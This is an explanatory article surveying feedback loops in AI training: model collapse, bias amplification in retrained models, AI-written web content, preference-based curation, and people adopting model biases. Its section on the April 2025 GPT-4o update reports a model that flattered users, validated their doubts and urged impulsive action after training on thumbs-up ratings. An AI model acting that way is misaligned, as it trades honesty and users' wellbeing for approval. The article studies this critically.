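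These trials restarted from the original model in every round, so the trait could pass from one round to the next only through the text. When Roe and colleagues instead kept training the same model and taught it to prefer its latest responses to those of the original model, the traits often kept growing. Restarting from the original model each round mostly prevented this, even with the same kind of preference training.

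Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found more growth in gender bias. They trained a small language model on 27,752 professional biographies, then on biographies that it had partly written. They tested it on real biographies by asking it to choose between two related occupations, such as nurse and physician. When each round of training continued from the previous round's model, a score for the difference between its success rates for men and women rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. The gap widened in women's favour for nurses and in men's favour for professors.

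When each round restarted from the earlier checkpoint, most of the increase came in the first round, as in imSitu. The score jumped to 17.5 and then showed no steady trend, ending at 17.9. With a different method of generating the biographies, the continuously trained model's score peaked at 18.8 in the second round and was back at 13.5 by the fifth. By then, the model had also become much worse at identifying occupations.

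Proskurina and colleagues argue that the gender gap is an early warning because it grew while the model got better at predicting text. But they measured this on each round's own training text, which may be easier to predict simply because a model wrote it. On a general knowledge test, the continuously trained model's score fell from 42% to 32%. The first round supports their argument better, since the gender gap had already grown while the knowledge score had hardly changed. The model had only half a billion parameters, so much larger ones may behave differently.

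### When does a bias grow, persist or fade?

A bias can fade if it came from an early model and the human labels don't share it. Suppose the first model's labels are 10 points too high, and later models reproduce their training data faithfully. Each model trains only on the latest batch, in which people labelled a fifth of the examples and the previous model labelled the rest. The excess falls to 8 points, then 6.4, and is about 1 point after ten rounds. If developers keep all the old data instead, a starting dataset with a 10-point excess will still be about 6 points too high when it has grown tenfold.

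Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a more general version of this result. In his basic model, as with the bank whose predictions raised its default rate, the average outcome is β times the prediction plus a part that doesn't depend on the deployed model, which he calls the stable signal. With β at 1.2, the bank's default rate kept rising. He shows that retraining can still settle then if the developers add a penalty λ for large predictions, which reduces the effective feedback to β/(1 + λ). A penalty of 0.5 would reduce it from 1.2 to 0.8, so any difference between two starting models would shrink by a fifth each round.

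Predictions can still be unfair after they settle. In a photo-tagging loop, the human labels are the stable signal, so a prejudice that people keep adding to them persists however often developers retrain. The penalty also changes the size of the final predictions, although Hardt shows how to correct for this in the basic model by comparing successive versions.

A bias grows when each round of training adds to the skew in the data and there are too few human labels to limit it. Training can add skew because the model picks the likelier label in ambiguous cases, searches for the most probable text, or carries its weights over from one round of preference training to the next. A larger share of human labels lowers the limit on this growth, as does reducing the error that each round adds. In imSitu, reducing that error would have prevented most of the bias before the loop began.

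Feedback can also create a disparity if it is stronger for one group than for another. Hardt's main example is a video platform that promotes videos with a high predicted watch time. Suppose viewers would watch two kinds of video for 10 minutes each without promotion, and every predicted minute adds 0.5 minutes of viewing for one kind but only 0.2 for the other. With repeated retraining, the predicted watch time settles at 20 minutes for the first kind and 12.5 for the second.

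## What happens when language models train on text written by language models?

In the last section's experiments, researchers deliberately trained language models on the output of earlier ones. This can also happen by accident, because developers take much of their training text from the web, where people now publish large amounts of AI writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of webpages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

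### How much of the web did models write?

The 24% estimate comes from 5.1 million pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. It covers only pages with at least 500 characters of text and leaves out anything behind a login, including much of social media. A page counts even if a model only edited it, so the share of words written by models may differ from 24%.

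Software that detects AI writing misses some of it and also flags some human writing. Suppose a detector catches a share s of AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones. If the true share of AI pages is p, then

flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

which gives p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

To find f, Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on 30 crawls from before 2022, when almost every flag had to be a mistake. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages, but 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. To find s, they used texts of known origin, and the detector caught about 72% of the English texts written entirely by a model. With those English figures, if the detector flagged 30% of pages, the true share would be about 38%. The full method applies this correction to many kinds of page at once, allows the error rates to change after 2021, and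 carries the uncertainty through to the final range of 22.9% to 24.4%.

A commercial detector supported the assumption about the old crawls. It flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, while the main detector had flagged 1,593 of them.

The estimate rests mostly on one detector. The researchers ran a second on pages with English text, but according to their fitted model, it did hardly better than chance on webpages. In other languages, the main detector caught only 36% of AI text in tests, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that the tests didn't include. The estimate for these pages depends on the catch rate. If the detector flagged 6% of pages with no false positives, the true share would be 17% at a catch rate of 36%, but 12% at a catch rate of 50%. The published figure is 17.0% for non-English pages and 32.8% for English ones.

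AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. It appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked of six tiers and 11.6% in the most-linked. The two least-linked tiers, which include small businesses and personal sites, hold 71% of all pages and accounted for 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021, so the growth was only slightly concentrated there. The share of pages with AI text was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites.

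These figures don't measure the share of AI text in a training set, because developers filter and weight what they collect. Suppose a filter keeps one in ten human pages. If it keeps one in twenty AI pages, AI pages will make up 14% of the training set. If it scores their fluent style highly and keeps one in five, they will make up 39%. Developers can also use crawls from before 2022, or add synthetic text on purpose. Visokay and colleagues write that the effect on later models depends on how developers weight the web in training.

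### How model collapse works

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about this loop. It defines model collapse as the pollution of each new generation's training set by generated data, which causes later models to represent reality inaccurately. A model loses rare content in early collapse, and by late collapse its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

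Rare expressions disappear mainly because every training set is a finite sample. Suppose that each generation trains on 1,000 sentences written by the previous one, and a regional expression appears in one sentence per thousand. The chance that the next sample doesn't contain it is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. A model that reproduces its training data exactly will then never use the expression again. Of many expressions this rare, about 73% will have disappeared after five generations and 84% after ten. The survivors become more common, so the average share of such expressions stays the same while their variety shrinks. An expression that began in 50 sentences per thousand would almost certainly survive all ten generations.

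Shumailov and colleagues prove that, in this idealised setting with no new real data, the process always ends with a single item repeated forever. They prove a similar result for a model that fits a bell curve to its data. The estimated variance is correct on average in each generation, but it still tends towards zero because equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance.

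As with the urn model of policing, the proof doesn't establish that this happens quickly. With 100 examples per generation, the typical variance shrinks by about 1% each time and takes around 70 generations to halve. With 10,000 examples, it takes around 7,000 generations.

Two other kinds of error can speed up or slow down the process. A model may be unable to represent its data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The training method can also introduce errors, however much data there is.

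The researchers tested collapse in language using OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. They then trained a chain of models, each on text generated by the one before, and perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points. Later models also produced some sequences that the first model would almost never have produced.

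When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance dropped only slightly. These models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real data may not explain all of the improvement. The chains generated their text with beam search, the method that multiplied quotation marks in Taori and Hashimoto's GPT-2 experiment. Some of the damage may therefore have come from always searching for the most probable text, and a chain that sampled its words might have degraded more slowly.

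### Why keeping the original data helps

Each model in the first OPT-125m chain trained only on the latest generated text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) studied adding each new batch of synthetic data to all earlier data, including the original real data, and found that the models did not collapse.

Suppose a model learns only one number, the average sentence length, and the random error in each batch of text is typically one word. If every model trains on the latest batch alone, the errors accumulate, and after 100 generations the typical error is 10 words (the square root of 100). If developers keep all the batches and train each model on all of them, the second batch is only half of the data, the third is a third, and so on, so the hundredth batch moves the average by only a hundredth of its own error. The squared errors add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds 1.65,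 so the typical error stays below 1.3 words however many generations follow.

Keeping old data can stop random errors from accumulating, even though real text becomes a tiny part of the collection, but it only slows a consistent bias. Suppose every model writes sentences half a word longer than those it trained on. If each model trains only on the latest batch, sentences will be 50 words too long after 100 generations. If each trains on all the batches, the excess is half of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which comes to 2.6 words after 100 generations and 3.7 after 1,000. This sum grows slowly but has no limit. Keeping the bias bounded requires new human data in every round, as in Taori and Hashimoto's theorem.

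### What researchers still dispute

Researchers now disagree mostly about which conditions are realistic and what counts as collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that a model trained on accumulated data can avoid collapse and still end up worse than one trained only on real data. The paper also describes a result showing that combining the real data with synthetic data from only the latest model avoids collapse if the synthetic share is small.

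*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse to a gradual loss of information about the real data, and asks how much data developers would need to prevent it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* itself lists at least four phenomena that researchers have studied under similar names:

- error that grows without limit
- output that narrows to one or a few types
- output that becomes uniform
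- flaws from earlier models that later ones exaggerate

Its own experiments used randomly sampled text, and it left open what would happen if models always chose the most probable continuation.

Developers with access to old crawls are in a better position than those who train each model only on the previous model's output. Common Crawl has published its scans since 2008, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of current pages still contain no AI text. This makes complete collapse through web data unlikely. Old crawls help less with topics people have only written about since 2022, or with languages that already had little text online.

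### Does fairness fail before quality?

A model can keep producing varied text and still become more prejudiced, so researchers have begun to measure social bias separately from collapse. Proskurina and colleagues found a growing gender gap in an experiment with biographies. They call this "fairness collapse" and argue that it appears before a model's general quality declines. In their main result, the gap for a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, rose from 13.2 to 19.4 with continuous training.

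This score squares the differences between the model's success rates for men and women in 28 occupations before averaging them, so large differences count more. Attorneys, nurses and pastors account for more than half of the final sum of squares. When the model had to choose between attorney and paralegal, it recognised male attorneys 49 percentage points more often than female ones, up from 21 points before it trained on synthetic text.

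The same model lost ten points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but a control experiment suggests that synthetic text caused little of this decline. The researchers also trained the model for five rounds on the human biographies alone. It then scored 34.6% on MMLU, compared with 33.8% for the model trained on partly synthetic text in four of its five rounds. The gender gap was 12.6 with human biographies alone and 20.4 with partly synthetic text.

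Repeated training on a narrow set of biographies therefore seems to explain most of the lost knowledge, while the synthetic text explains most of the wider gender gap. The control also confirms that perplexity on a model's own training data is a poor sign of quality, since it fell from 16.1 to 12.0 even when the model was repeatedly trained on only human biographies.

Proskurina and colleagues generated biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, the model completed a real biography from its opening 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), so about half of the text was still human-written. In few-shot generation, it read three real biographies and then wrote an entirely new one. They tried each method with continuous training and with restarts.

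| Biographies | Model in each round | Gender gap, round 1 | Gender gap, round 5 | MMLU, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded | Continues | 15.8 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Seeded | Restarts | 17.5 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Few-shot | Continues | 16.4 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Few-shot | Restarts | 16.4 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

All four chains began with a gap of 13.2. Restarting left a smaller final gap with seeded biographies but a larger one with few-shot biographies, so the paper's conclusion that restarting partly reduces the problem holds only for seeded biographies.

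The small final gap in the third row does not indicate a better model. The model's MMLU score had fallen to about the level of guessing, and it chose the right occupation for 72% of biographies, down from 80%. Its gap for attorneys shrank from 44 points in the second round to almost nothing in the fifth, but its gap for personal trainers grew from 5 points to 32 over the whole experiment.

In the first round, the gap widened in all four chains while MMLU fell by less than two points. After that, the gap was too erratic to serve as an early warning. Between the fourth and fifth rounds of the first chain, for example, the difference for fashion models went from 21 points in women's favour to 24 points in men's.

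### Political slant in generated news

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, found that bias and quality worsened together. They trained Llama3.1-8B to continue US news articles, then had it write the training text for the next round. They also reduced one political side's share of the articles from 40% to 22% over three rounds, to imitate a group of users gradually leaving. A classifier judged whether the model's continuations of 1,000 balanced articles leaned left or right.

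The share that leaned right rose from 0.559 to 0.714 after three rounds. In a comparison chain with the same changing mix of articles but only human text, it rose to 0.598. The changing mix accounts for about 4 percentage points of the increase, and the synthetic text for about 12. Coherence, scored from 0 to 3, fell from 2.54 to 2.25, with nearly all of the drop in the first round. This is evidence against the idea that quality fails later, although coherence scores and MMLU measure different things.

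Starting again from the base model each round reduced the effect, and the right-leaning share reached 0.649 with synthetic text and 0.609 with human text. In an experiment with another model, Llama2-7B, the simulated departure of users also mattered less than the synthetic text. The share rose from 0.58 to 0.71 when the users stayed the same, and to 0.74 when the simulation included departures.

The researchers set in advance when users would leave, so the experiment doesn't show that real readers would leave. The paper is also inconsistent about the starting mixture of articles. Most were left-leaning according to the main text, but the ratios in the appendix imply that most were right-leaning.

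Text on the web comes from many different models, whose habits do not necessarily cancel out. In a test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, half of the synthetic text came from Llama3.1-8B instead, and the right-leaning share still rose from 0.62 to 0.72.

### Is this slant a form of collapse?

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on 1,518 news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Still, 53.7% of the articles it generated leaned right. The researchers then trained each new model only on articles generated by the previous one, and the right-leaning share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation before levelling off.

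GPT-2 already leaned this way before the researchers trained it, with only about 5% of its articles leaning left. The researchers also generated text deterministically, so the model always produced its most likely continuation, much like the photo tagger that labelled every ambiguous woman as a nurse. This may have made the slant grow faster than random sampling would have.

In this experiment, keeping some real articles in the training data controlled both the slant and the decline in quality. When the researchers instead started with only centrist articles, keeping some real articles preserved quality but didn't stop the bias from growing. This is good evidence that a developer can prevent collapse and still have a bias problem.

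The researchers also looked for internal causes by comparing 66 versions of GPT-2. They tested which of the model's 9,216 neurons (its small computing units) changed along with political slant and which with text quality. The two sets were largely different. This is weaker evidence, because a test at the usual 5% level would pick out about 460 neurons by chance for each measure, and two chance selections would rarely overlap. A correlation also doesn't show that a neuron causes either change.

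The studies differ on whether keeping all the earlier data helps. Wang, Cai and colleagues report that keeping the data slowed the growth of bias but did not bring it back towards neutral. They understood the GPT-2 study to have found otherwise. Their result is what we would expect for a consistent bias, given the sentence-length example.

### A gap that closed because results got worse

Wang, Cai and colleagues report in their abstract that the loop "increases preference bias and decreases disparate bias". The decrease comes from a separate experiment on mathematics, where disparate bias was the difference in a model's accuracy between easy problems from Chinese school exams and hard ones from international olympiads. Because the experiment compared groups of problems, not groups of people, it does not show that training on synthetic text makes models fairer to people.

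The gap shrank, but overall accuracy also fell. If a model's accuracy dropped from 80% to 60% on easy problems and from 30% to 20% on hard ones, the gap would narrow from 50 points to 40. Wang, Cai and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to poor synthetic data that reduced the models' ability. When they kept the earlier data, accuracy fell less and the gap narrowed less, so a developer who tracked only the gap would have preferred the less accurate model.

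### Choosing which generated text to keep

To reduce the political slant, Wang, Cai and colleagues generated several continuations of each article and chose among them with this score:

reward = 1 × fluency + 3 × similarity

Fluency ranges from 0 to 1. Similarity is +1 if the continuation is close enough to the one in the original article, and −1 if not. A continuation that passes the similarity test scores at least 3 and one that fails scores at most −2, so fluency only affects the ranking among continuations with the same similarity result.

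The method also takes more training examples from the group that is leaving. Suppose this group supplies 1,100 of 5,000 prompts. Under the published rule, the developer generates seven continuations for each of these prompts and keeps the best two or three, which yields 2,925 examples. The other group supplies 3,900 prompts but only 2,075 examples.

In tests with Qwen2.5-1.5B, this strategy was the most effective of five against the slant in news text. In another task, which measured a preference for factual over creative writing, it came second to keeping the earlier data.

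The method requires the original human continuation of every article, but no political labels. A developer who has those continuations could train on them directly, and training on human text barely increased the slant in the Llama3.1-8B experiment. The method would be more useful for prompts from real users if faithful answers could be identified without the human text. The researchers warn that badly chosen rules could introduce new biases.

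They also trained the model to prefer its more fluent continuations. Fluency improved, and the right-leaning share fell from 0.63 to 0.61. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, continued training on preferences often strengthened a trait. The effect seems to depend on what the preferences reward.

### Wikipedias in small languages

Some of the clearest cases outside the laboratory come from Wikipedia editions in languages with few speakers. Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review in September 2025 that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of the Greenlandic edition. A growing number of them had pasted in machine translations that contained invented words and basic errors of fact. The edition's administrator, Kenneth Wehr, deleted most of the articles and eventually asked Wikipedia to close the edition, and its language committee agreed.

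Wikipedia can be one of the largest online sources of text in such a language, so developers who want their models to handle the language have a strong reason to collect these pages. A model trained on them would learn the translator's mistakes as if they were normal usage, and people could then use that model to write more pages.

The Greenlandic case documents only the first half of this loop. It shows that machine-written text filled a source that developers use, but not that any particular model trained on the bad pages or became worse at Greenlandic as a result. Models also handle small languages badly because they have trained on so little text in those languages, so poor output alone isn't enough to show contamination.

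Web-wide estimates are little help in judging how much AI text a small Wikipedia edition contains. Wikimedia's sites belong to the most-linked tier, where AI text is least common, but a small edition may be far from that average. Visokay and colleagues also had too little test data to measure their detector's accuracy in individual languages other than English. Keeping the original human text, the usual protection, does little for a language whose speakers wrote hardly any of its Wikipedia.

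## What happens when human and AI preferences select the training data?

Human choices often filter generated text and pictures before they reach a training set. The image generator Midjourney shows its users four pictures for each request, and they pick one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a dataset for training image models, contains only the pictures that users enlarged. Other choices become training data as scores. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, and a click on a recommended video becomes a record that the viewer wanted to watch it.

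Learning from such choices can improve a product, as it did for Cursor's code suggestions. It also decides whose tastes shape the next model.

### Repeated selection

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when a model trains again and again on its users' favourite outputs. In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks one, with chances proportional to each output's appeal (e^r, where r is the reward the user gets from it). The next version of the model then produces outputs in the same proportions as the picks. When K is large, each output's probability changes by this rule:

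new probability = old probability × appeal / average appeal

Suppose a model produces two pictures equally often, with appeals of 1.5 and 1. The first picture's share becomes 0.5 × 1.5 / 1.25, or 60%, and it keeps rising.

| Rounds of selection | Share of the favoured picture | Average appeal | Variance of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.25 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 60% | 1.30 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 69% | 1.35 | 0.053 |
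| 3 | 77% | 1.39 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 98% | 1.49 | 0.004 |

Each round raises average appeal by the variance in appeal divided by the average, which is 0.05 in the first round. Selection can therefore raise average appeal only while outputs differ in appeal, and it removes those differences. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average rises towards the highest appeal the first model could produce, while the variance falls to zero. Someone who wants the less popular picture needs two attempts on average at the start, but about 59 after ten rounds.

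The process is slower when there are fewer pictures to choose from. With two, the favourite would reach 55% after one round, and with Midjourney's four it would reach 57.5%.

The rule closely resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers train a model to earn high ratings and penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. When K is large, t rounds of selection produce the same model as RLHF with a penalty of 1/t. People who post only their favourite pictures are in effect tuning future models to their taste, whether or not any developer planned it.

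Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on a model that generates small pictures in ten classes, with a classifier in place of the users. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. When the classifier favoured aeroplanes, aeroplanes came to dominate the output. In a second test, it favoured pictures it could classify confidently, whatever their class. The numbers of pictures in each class still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

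Real pictures prevented most of this. When they made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off. In the two-picture example, if half of every training set came from the original, evenly split data, the favourite's share would settle at about 59%.

### Whose choices count?

The people whose preferences select the training data may not resemble the people who will use the next model. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions is a set of rated AI pictures, and Ferbach and colleagues cite a warning in its documentation that the raters were mostly from Western, educated and rich societies. A model trained on those ratings later helped select pictures for another dataset, LAION-Aesthetics, so the raters' taste influenced the selection of pictures they had never seen.

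*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies selection by two groups with different tastes. It proves that both groups' favourites can survive without new real data. If neither group has much interest in the other's favourites, each group's share of the outputs approaches its share of the choices. A group that makes 80% of the choices then gets about 80% of the outputs, even if it is only half the population.

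The result depends on strong differences in taste. Suppose that one group prefers photographs to drawings by 1.5 to 1 and makes 80% of the choices, and the other group has the opposite taste. When drawings are rare, the majority's choices multiply the drawings' share by 1/1.5 and the minority's multiply it by 1.5. The weighted average is 0.8/1.5 + 0.2 × 1.5, or 0.83, which is below 1, so drawings die out. With preferences of 10 to 1, the average is 2.08, and rare drawings recover. The table shows the final share of photographs under the large-K rule.

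| Strength of each group's preference | Photographs, if their fans make 55% of choices | Photographs, if their fans make 80% of choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 75% | 100% |
| 3 to 1 | 60% | 100% |
| 10 to 1 | 56% | 87% |
| 100 to 1 | 55% | 81% |

Mild preferences are thus more dangerous to a minority than strong ones. Even if most people only slightly dislike drawings, the model can stop producing them.

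### Models that train on each other's favourites

On the web, one model's selected outputs can end up in another model's training data. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analysed two models that each train on a mixture of real data, raw synthetic data and selected synthetic data, some of it from the other model. Under assumptions like those of performative prediction (a bowl-shaped loss and data that respond only weakly to the models), both models reach a stable point if every round includes enough real data.

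For an isolated model, more selected data makes the outputs fit users' preferences better. With two models, it can make the fit worse, either because the other model's users want different things or because the two models' responses distort the change. In one example, a caption model and an image model train on each other's output. Users' choices push the captions one unit towards what the users want and one unit away from a second property. Once both models have adjusted, the users gain 1 from the first push but lose 1.5 from the second, a net loss of 0.5.

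The arithmetic is correct, but repeated retraining would never reach that stable point. With the example's numbers, part of any deviation from it grows by about 64% each time the models exchange data.

An experiment with two image generators is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues used a formula instead of human users to reward one generator for warm colours and the other for cool ones. They then raised the share of selected pictures in the warm generator's training data from 50% to 60%. This made its pictures warmer when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool generator. In one setting where that share was larger, the extra selection made its pictures less warm.

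Selection can also fail because the choices are noisy or manipulated. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* points out that this often happens in practice.

### Tastes that change with exposure

The theory so far treats preferences as fixed, but people may come to like what they often see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) assumes that users' preferences move a fraction β of the way towards the model's average output in each round. If the model trains only on selected synthetic data, any output with a large enough initial advantage can displace all others, and users' preferences come to match it. With enough real data, the system instead reaches the same outcome whatever users wanted at first.

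In the main test, an image generator covering ten classes trained for 20 rounds. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95%. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% real data, all ten classes kept nearly equal shares in both cases.

However, this test provides little evidence about changing tastes. With β at 0.01, at least 82% of the users' final preference came from their initial one, and Ferbach and colleagues had already seen aeroplanes take over with fixed preferences. Wei and colleagues report that varying β mainly changed how fast preferences drifted. For choices as sharp as those in the test, their mathematical guarantee applies only if synthetic data make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training set, although 10% did no visible harm in the experiment.

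### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

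For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer wins on the main signal alone. Once the ratings count more than half as much as the main signal, the flattering answer wins, even though the main signal hasn't changed.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it was likely to reward the same fault that training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

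After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to offer some updates to volunteers first. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback.

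This is good evidence that users' approval can push a deployed model toward harmful behavior, but the role of the thumbs ratings is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update after one round, so the episode can't show whether the fault would have grown.

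Separate evidence suggests that people reward flattery. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, which found that sycophantic answers increased users' trust in a model and their preference for it. These answers also made users less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others.

### The goblins

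A rewarded habit can pass into later models through text that models wrote, as happened with ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of this to an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

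The reward that trained the Nerdy style favoured answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. During training, mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instruction as in answers with it. OpenAI then found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, a later model. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward makes a habit more common, model-written answers containing the habit become training examples, and the next round of training strengthens it.

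OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding product, telling the model to avoid them.

Unlike the GPT-4o case, this one spans several models and includes evidence from the training data itself. But the reward had spread the habit before anyone reused the text, and OpenAI did not report training a model without the reused examples, so this account does not show how much of the increase came from the loop. The habit was easy to spot because goblins are rare in ordinary answers. A slight preference for one group's names, or for one side of a political argument, could spread in the same way and attract fewer complaints.

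### Recommenders see reactions only to what they show

A recommender system collects reactions only to the items it showed, just as a lender sees repayment only on the loans it made. Suppose one listener in ten clicks on each of two songs when it appears. A recommender shows the first song to 900 people and the second to 100, and records 90 clicks and 10. If it measures popularity by total clicks, it will rate the first song nine times as popular and keep showing the songs in that ratio.

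Dividing clicks by the number of times each song appeared would correct this error, since both rates are 10%. The correction does not help a song that few people have seen. If the recommender shows a new song with the same 10% click rate to ten listeners, there is a 35% chance that none of them will click. A system that drops songs with no clicks would then never collect enough data to show that this one was as good as the rest. As in lending, the remedy is to keep showing some unpromising items to a few people.

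Some recommenders now use language models to write descriptions of their users, which can add another error to the loop. If a description wrongly states that someone loves horror films, the person will see more of them, and every click will seem to confirm the description.

### AI judges and AI text

Developers can also have a language model choose between outputs, which is cheaper than asking people. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes a study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng in which models rated their own writing above that of other models, even when human annotators found the texts equally good. It also cites a study by Laurito and colleagues, which found that language models favour text written by such models over text written by people.

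Suppose a pool holds equal numbers of human and AI texts of the same quality, and a model judge favours AI text by 1.5 to 1. If it chooses one text from each mixed pair, 60% of the texts it keeps will be AI-written. More ratings from the same judge won't remove the bias, and a second model may not either if it also favours AI text. Developers can measure the bias by having people rate a sample of the same texts without knowing who wrote them.

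### People who pick up a model's bias

If working with a model changes people's judgements, it may also change the labels and ratings they later supply. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments on such changes in judgement, with 1,401 participants.

In the first experiment, 50 people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time. The cause is similar to the one behind the photo tagger calling every ambiguous woman a nurse. When the researchers trained the network on random labels, 53% of them "sad", it answered "sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate labels altered to contain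 the same three-point bias, it added no further bias.

New participants then judged the faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. The share of "sad" among their first answers, given before they saw the network's, rose from 49.9% beforehand to an average of 56.3% during the experiment, and to 61.4% in the last block of trials. A comparison group that saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change. Part of the difference came from what participants believed about the source of the answers, since those who wrongly believed that the network was a person reached only 55.3% in the last block.

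In a second experiment, 120 participants estimated the percentage of moving dots that were travelling to the right. After they practised with an algorithm that overestimated by 25 percentage points, their own overestimates rose from 0.6 points to 2.7, a small effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.28). In a follow-up with 50 people who used only the biased algorithm, the overestimate reached 5 points. An accurate algorithm improved people's judgements by as much as the biased one harmed them, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

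The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a real image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. The 100 participants chose which of six people, of different races and genders, was most likely to be a financial manager, and initially picked the white man 32% of the time. This share rose significantly among those who then saw the generated pictures, but not among those who saw abstract patterns.

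In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men applying for jobs, with the help of a simulated AI system. Without AI advice, people chose the groups at equal rates. With racially biased advice, they picked the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time and resisted only when the bias was extreme and obvious, according to the summary of the study in *BiasLab* (Marin-Llobet and colleagues, 2026).

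Wilson and colleagues found that people could still follow AI advice in some circumstances even when they considered it poor or unimportant. Bias was 13% lower when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious bias, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

According to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, the study covered 1,526 hiring scenarios, or about three per person. It shows that people follow biased advice while they can see it, whereas in the face experiment people's independent answers changed. No real jobs were at stake, and the researchers set the AI's bias themselves. Real models can be biased too. In a separate test, University of Washington researchers found that three language models ranking CVs favoured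 white-associated names 85% of the time.

### Has anyone observed the full circle?

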